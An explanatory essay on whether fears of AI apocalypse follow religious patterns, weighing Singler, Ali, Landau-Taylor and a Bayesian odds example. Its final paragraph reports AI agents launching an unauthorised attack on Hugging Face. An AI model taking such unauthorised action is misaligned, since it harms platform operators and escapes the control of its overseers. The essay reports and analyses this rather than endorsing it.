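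People sometimes even respond better to a machine when they perceive a mind in it. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a robot brought people food during a film and then asked for help tidying the room. People who rated the robot as more agentic helped it sooner. A defender of Singler could reply that calm people may be suppressing their unease, and *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* does cite evidence that people deny minds to robots to cope with uncanny feelings. But if the theory treats both fear and calm as support, no observation can count against it.

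The theory is weakest at explaining the fear of machines that are merely competent. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes the worry of many AI researchers that a powerful system might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Such a system would have to plan well, but it would not have to feel or hate anything. Singler could stretch "mind" to include planning, but people already expect computers to plan and calculate, so a computer that does this is hardly out of place. One tweet in her article came from someone who had watched AlphaGo "to see how smart it was" and ended up scared. The machine's skill could explain that reaction, even if the person sensed no mind inside it. Mind out of place therefore seems to explain the creepiness of robots better than the fear of extinction.

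### Whose anxiety?

Ali also traces visions of AI to anxiety, but specifically to the anxiety of white people. He uses "White Crisis" to describe a situation in which other people challenge white dominance and white people feel threatened. He finds it in books from Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) to Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017). He uses "The World" to mean the order that Europeans built through conquest after 1492, so for him the end of the world can mean the end of that order. Europeans long classed themselves as human and others as less than human. Ali argues that as others contest this, transhumanism changes the categories so that white people become transhuman and everyone else is merely human. He says White Crisis contributes to transhumanism and makes it more urgent, but he does not say it is the only cause.

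Ali would probably give more weight to Singler's demographics than she does. She records that white European men ran the conference and that 2,059 of the 3,181 people in the LessWrong survey were white and non-Hispanic, but her explanation is about what "we" perceive and where "we" expect minds to be. Ali's complaint about Geraci's "our" applies here too. He could add that the fear of becoming inferior and dominated is new mainly to people whose ancestors dominated others. Singler acknowledges part of the gap in a note, saying that research on AI stories from beyond the English-speaking West will make the subject worth revisiting.

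The demographics fit Ali's account, but they don't favour it over others. A society of philosophy and engineering students at an elite British university might well be mostly white and male whatever it discussed. Fear of AI also extends far beyond such groups. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of American adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. Evidence that white people fear AI more than others with similar education and jobs would support Ali's account.

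### Conversations with an apparent mind

When Singler proposed the idea of "mind out of place", her main example was a machine that did not exist. Five years later she could study a working one, Claude 3 Opus, a language model from the company Anthropic. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, had held two long conversations with it in March 2024. The longer one ran to 43,000 words and was mostly about the model's supposed consciousness. In the other, the model played Maitreya, the future Buddha, and mixed Hindu, Christian and Gnostic images with talk of the singularity.

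Shanahan and Singler set aside whether any of this was true, as an ethnographer would with a believer, and traced where the images came from. But ethnographers try not to lead the people they interview, and Shanahan deliberately steered the model, introducing both Maitreya and the word "mindfire", which echoes Moravec's Mind Fire. The conversations show how fluently a language model can reproduce apocalyptic language, but are poor evidence of what it would produce unprompted.

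The human reactions matter more for Singler's theory. Some users find friendship or solace in chatbots, while others come to harm because they trust or depend on them too much. One person on social media compared another user's experiments with Claude to approaching "an alien creature with neither fear nor aggression". The idea of mind out of place can allow for such warmth if people now expect to meet something like a mind in a computer. In that case, anxiety should fall as chatbots spread. Yet in the survey research that Pauketat and colleagues cite, Americans' expectation of harm from AI rose between 2021 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. Two years may be too short for people to get used to chatbots, and they also heard many more warnings about AI in those years.

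There is better evidence for Singler's view that prophecy is a form of action. Some of the people in the 2024 paper believe in hyperstition, the idea that telling a story can help make it come true. This could plausibly happen with language models, because they learn from their training text what sorts of character an AI can be. Stories about kind or murderous AIs could therefore influence how later models behave. Prophecies can also affect markets. An AI agent called Terminal of Truths posted mock prophecies based on an obscene internet meme, and an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency based on them. Within just over a week, investors had pushed the coin's total value above $500 million.

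## Does a religious pattern make warnings about AI less credible?

A reader could conclude from Singler's article that people who fear AI are only retelling the story of Judgement Day with machines in it, and that nobody needs to listen to them. That conclusion depends on three separate claims: that warnings about AI resemble religious apocalypses, that people believe the warnings because they live in a culture full of such stories, and that the warnings are therefore less likely to be correct.

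Singler argues throughout her article that warnings about AI resemble religious ones. She suggests that the pattern is inherited from religion when she says that transhumanists draw on religious language, perhaps unconsciously. She does not argue that this makes the warnings less likely to be true, and it would be hard for her to, because she declines to judge prophecies by their accuracy.

A warning can follow a religious pattern and still rest on evidence. A hydrologist who tells a town to leave before a flood sounds like Noah, but she may have based her warning on a river gauge. Even if she took up hydrology because she loved the story of Noah, the gauge would still show how high the water was.

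### What Singler has said since

In their introduction to *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which they edited, Singler and Fraser Watts collect cases in which people on both sides of arguments about AI used religious words as insults. In 1964 Anatol Rapaport wrote that those who denied that computers could think had only one defence left, a non-rational "commitment against idolatry". A few years later the philosopher Peter Geach called belief in machine intelligence idolatry, and Guy Robinson wondered whether this was just "name calling". In 1980 John Searle argued that a computer could manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them, and Douglas Hofstadter called Searle's article a "religious diatribe against AI". Since machines either can think or can't, one side must have been applying the label to a correct view.

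The Google engineer Blake Lemoine met a similar response in 2022, when he said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Technologists mocked him, even more so once they learned about his religious beliefs. There were good reasons to doubt him, since a chatbot trained on human conversation will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, but his ordination as a mystic Christian priest did not make his claim less credible.

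Singler does not use "religious" as an insult. She told Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, an interview about her work, that religion "should not be a dirty word". She thinks people who dismiss religion miss a chance to reflect on their own discussions of AI, and whatever is useful in thousands of years of religious thought about the same questions.

She has been more definite than she was in 2019 that ideas about AI draw on religious ones. In her Farsight interview, she says that a Protestant, Western European sensibility mostly shapes how Europeans and North Americans picture AI as a god. According to *The Ethics of Everything*, AI and Faith's review of the *Companion*, her chapter in the book shows that metaphors for superintelligence borrow from religious expression. But people who use a religious metaphor, like people who joke about Skynet, may have come to the belief they are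 expressing in some other way.

Another chapter in the book, Herzfeld's *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), comes closer to a verdict. Herzfeld describes AI as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. Herzfeld also notes that groups expecting salvation from outside have flourished in times of stress, and answers the question of whether AI will save or destroy humanity with "Probably neither". This is Herzfeld's answer, not that of Singler, who edited the book. It also doesn't follow from the comparison with millenarianism, since people can wait a long time for something that does eventually arrive.

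Singler returned to the subject in September 2026, in a debate held by the Religion Media Centre in Britain. Bowring (2026), in *RMC Briefing*, explains that the debate followed a series of warnings that AI could kill humanity within the decade through viruses or collapsing infrastructure. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Singler argued that the issue was how people describe and explain the risks, rather than whether AI is dangerous. She compared the singularity with the Rapture, in which God lifts chosen believers to himself at the end of the world. She also asked why people keep imagining AI's future as either salvation or annihilation. It's a fair question, because those two endings leave out most possible futures, including one in which AI makes some people rich and others unemployed.

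Steven Croft, the former Bishop of Oxford, replied that people should not dismiss the dangers as a modern myth, even when they are described in religious language. Croft, who had worked on AI in the House of Lords, complained that political leaders had failed to take warnings seriously for a decade while AI spread through warfare, health care and education.

Croft and Singler disagree less than this exchange suggests, because she had not dismissed the dangers and his examples were not about extinction, the subject of the debate. In *Book review*, his review of the *Companion*, Croft (2025) had asked for less attention to speculative risks and more to AI's present effects, including those on young people's mental health, the labour market and the environment. These are good reasons to take AI seriously, but they do little to show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

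Readers can easily infer more from the comparison than Singler claims. In the centre's news bulletin, *Religion news 25 September 2026*, Peacock (2026) summarised one point by saying that resistance to the acceleration of AI is "linked to religious ideas of the apocalypse". Someone who read only that line could take the link as a reason to ignore the resistance.

### The argument from failed prophecies

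Other people do argue that the likeness counts against the warnings, including some effective altruists. They ask readers to imagine a stranger who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. According to the stranger, people will all die or live in hell on earth if they have not prepared. If they have, they will enjoy heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. If the stranger spoke of a superintelligent machine instead of God, they would sound like someone asking for money for AI safety research.

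The argument is that people have heard many claims of this kind and all have been wrong so far, so a sensible listener should start with a probability close to zero that a new one is true. Agreement among experts within the movement should not raise that probability much, because earlier prophets also had learned followers.

People who compare warnings about AI to religion need not conclude that AI is safe. Some accept that there may be technical reasons for concern, and mainly want those who worry about AI to realise that they sound messianic to outsiders. That more modest point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true.

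A more demanding version contrasts AI with climate change. Climate scientists also predict catastrophes, but they reason from known physical causes and make forecasts that others can check. Researchers checked 17 older projections of global warming and found that ten matched the observed warming. AI researchers have a worse record. By 1972, many who had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 were far from fulfilling their high hopes. Japan's government put about $850 million into its Fifth Generation project, which ended in disappointment in 1992.

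The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust the dates that AI researchers give. They are a weaker reason to think that a powerful AI would be safe, because most of them were about how soon machines would become capable, not about what capable machines would do. Recent forecasts have also underestimated progress. Croft pointed out in the debate that its pace had surprised even the AI companies, which had repeatedly revised their timelines.

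Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, describes a longer record of failed predictions in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He finds no popular fear of technology ending civilisation until after the First World War. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about seven percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Later generations feared worldwide radiation, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a planet too hot to live on.

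Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the description without the caveats. People lose interest after 20 or 30 years, often without anyone having refuted the original argument.

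### Which past cases count?

Both arguments estimate how likely AI warnings are to be true by grouping them with earlier warnings, and the estimate depends on which group, or reference class, they use. AI warnings look very unlikely to be true when grouped with predictions of the Second Coming, but more credible when grouped with warnings about atomic weapons or pandemics. In 1942, a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, though nobody could say when, and that humanity had to prepare. In January 2020, a doctor could have said that a new disease might kill millions unless a whole province locked down. Both would have sounded alarmist, but they would have been right about most of the important points.

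The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is perhaps the closest parallel to what people fear from AI, because a small group with better technology overcame a much larger society. An Aztec official in 1519 might have ignored reports of armed strangers on the coast because priests had so often been wrong about the end of the world. Within about two years, the strangers and their local allies had taken the capital.

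These examples show that people sometimes face sudden and enormous change. They don't show how often such warnings are right, because the people who cite them already knew the outcomes when they chose them. The physicist of 1942 would have been right about the bomb, but if he had predicted extinction, he would so far have been wrong.

Landau-Taylor's list has problems too. There has never been a large nuclear war, so predictions of what one would do have not failed. He argues that smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 and from Canadian wildfires in 2017 behaved differently from the smoke in nuclear winter models, but neither case was much like a hundred burning cities. People may have prevented other disasters by heeding the warnings. He acknowledges that most wealthy countries required industry to cut pollution in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone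 layer. Finally, nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of past predictions of it will contain only false ones, however dangerous the world has been.

Landau-Taylor says that Christian millenarian movements only "rhyme a little bit" with modern fears of technology, because the Christians expected Christ to bring about a permanent utopia. He thinks each prediction needs judging on its technical merits. His more serious objection, which doesn't rest on religion, is that people who warn about AI jump from showing that a disaster is possible to saying that it will happen soon. He cites a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who admitted assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" to advanced AI because it was simpler to analyse.

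This objection would be just as strong if Christianity had never existed. It also mainly concerns timing, and a danger that might be five or fifty years away could still justify preparing now. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates. This means he can't be embarrassed when a predicted date passes, as the Millerites were, but it also makes his warning harder to test.

### How close is the resemblance?

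The likeness is strongest when disaster comes before paradise. Ruby Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council in February 2026, describes stories in which upheaval prepares the way for a new Eden. Singler similarly said in the debate that talk of extinction includes the idea of a new world after the destruction. This pattern fits people who expect AI to sweep away existing institutions and build better ones, but it fits Yudkowsky poorly because he treats extinction and paradise as alternative outcomes. By Landau-Taylor's account, he thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone unless researchers succeed in aligning its goals with human ones, in which case it would create a permanent utopia.

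In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, James Hughes (2012) quotes a Wikipedia list of further differences. Hughes, himself a transhumanist, presumes that the list was written by a Singularitarian, someone who expects the singularity and often wants to bring it about. According to the list, humans would cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, insiders have no special privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. The list also includes the claim that evidence supports belief in the singularity, which is what critics dispute.

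The most important difference between the Book of Revelation and warnings about AI is human control. In Revelation, God has settled how history ends, so believers have reason to make peace with God but cannot prevent the end. If AI threatens extinction, people would have built the threat and only people could prevent it, so someone who believes the warnings has reason to study how AI systems fail or to campaign for regulation.

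Religion News Service compares prophets who urge people to repent with people who urge AI developers to solve the alignment problem. In the Book of Jonah, the people of Nineveh repent, and God changes his mind and spares the city. But preventing an AI disaster would require changing the machines or not building them, and outsiders can check whether either has happened.

Replies like these are aimed at the general charge that fear of AI is religion in disguise, rather than at Singler, who leaves open whether the fear is justified.

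### Does it matter where the belief came from?

If some people would believe in an AI apocalypse whether or not AI was dangerous, because of the stories they grew up with, their belief would be no evidence about AI. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It removes a reason to believe a claim without showing that the claim is false. Similarly, a stopped clock that reads three gives no reason to think it is three o'clock, though it may be.

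In National Catholic Reporter, Dylan Baker, lead research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, compares certain people in AI, who have billions of dollars to act on their ideas, to people who turn to cults when the future seems frightening. Baker suspects that the AI figures absorbed a lot of science fiction when young. The same article quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who wants to wake the public up so that it pressures politicians. Baker may be right about the billionaires' psychology, but readers still have to look at Hinton's reasons to judge whether he is right. Sceptics can have motives too, since a company that sells AI benefits if the public thinks only cranks are afraid of it.

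Motives matter most when the only evidence is people's word. Landau-Taylor objects to surveys that ask researchers when superhuman AI will arrive, because collecting many guesses does not make them informative. If those guesses are also partly shaped by old stories about the end of the world, the surveys are even less informative. This objection applies much less to an experiment that a hostile sceptic can repeat.

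It is also uncertain how much people's ideas about AI owe to Christianity in particular. Hughes admits that his own movement includes millennial thinking. He calls the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect", and says that most of them expect to be among the lucky, well-connected people who merge with superintelligence while others are left behind. But he finds similar hopes in many cultures. In one Buddhist text, a coming Buddha sets up a kingdom without war or want, where people live to be 80,000 years old. These parallels make a specifically Christian explanation less convincing, although they don't refute Geraci's evidence that Japanese and Indian ideas about AI differed from Western ones.

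Hughes's history also includes a millennial hope that partly came true. In 1626 Francis Bacon imagined an island where scientists worked to conquer disease, prolong life and control pain, and doctors have since made considerable progress on all three. Hughes places him in a tradition that turned religious hopes for a transformed body into scientific projects. Someone who had dismissed Bacon's programme because it sounded like the resurrection would have been wrong about medicine.

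### An example with odds

Suppose a woman thinks a warning about AI has a 10 percent chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 9. She then notices that it resembles a religious prediction of an apocalypse. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by the probability that a correct warning would have this resemblance, divided by the probability that a false one would.

If real and false alarms are equally likely to sound apocalyptic, her odds stay at 1 to 9. If false alarms are twice as likely to sound that way, her odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5.3 percent. If she then learns of independent technical evidence that is ten times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it is not, her odds rise to 10 to 18, or about 36 percent. Without the resemblance, they would have reached 10 to 9, or about 53 percent. The resemblance halves her odds in this example, a smaller effect than the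 tenfold increase from the technical evidence.

Nobody knows the true ratio. To estimate it, someone would have to collect real and false alarms and count how many of each sounded apocalyptic. The ratio might be close to one, because anyone who warns of a great danger will predict ruin and demand action, whether or not the danger is real. And if the woman chose 10 percent because so many prophets had been wrong, she has already allowed for the resemblance, so halving her odds would count the same fact twice.

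The evidence also has to be independent. If researchers who grew up on stories of doom look harder for alarming results than for reassuring ones, their evidence is weaker than it seems. If it only triples the odds of danger, they rise from 1:18 to 3:18, a probability of about 14 percent. An inherited religious pattern can make a warning less credible in this way, but a critic would have to show that it had biased the research.

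By 2026, some of the evidence about AI risk comes from the behaviour of existing systems. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, launched an unauthorised attack on the AI development platform Hugging Face. An attack on a software platform is far less serious than human extinction, and people can reasonably disagree about how much it should change estimates of that risk. To settle that, they would need to know what the agents did, why, and whether anyone could have stopped them.
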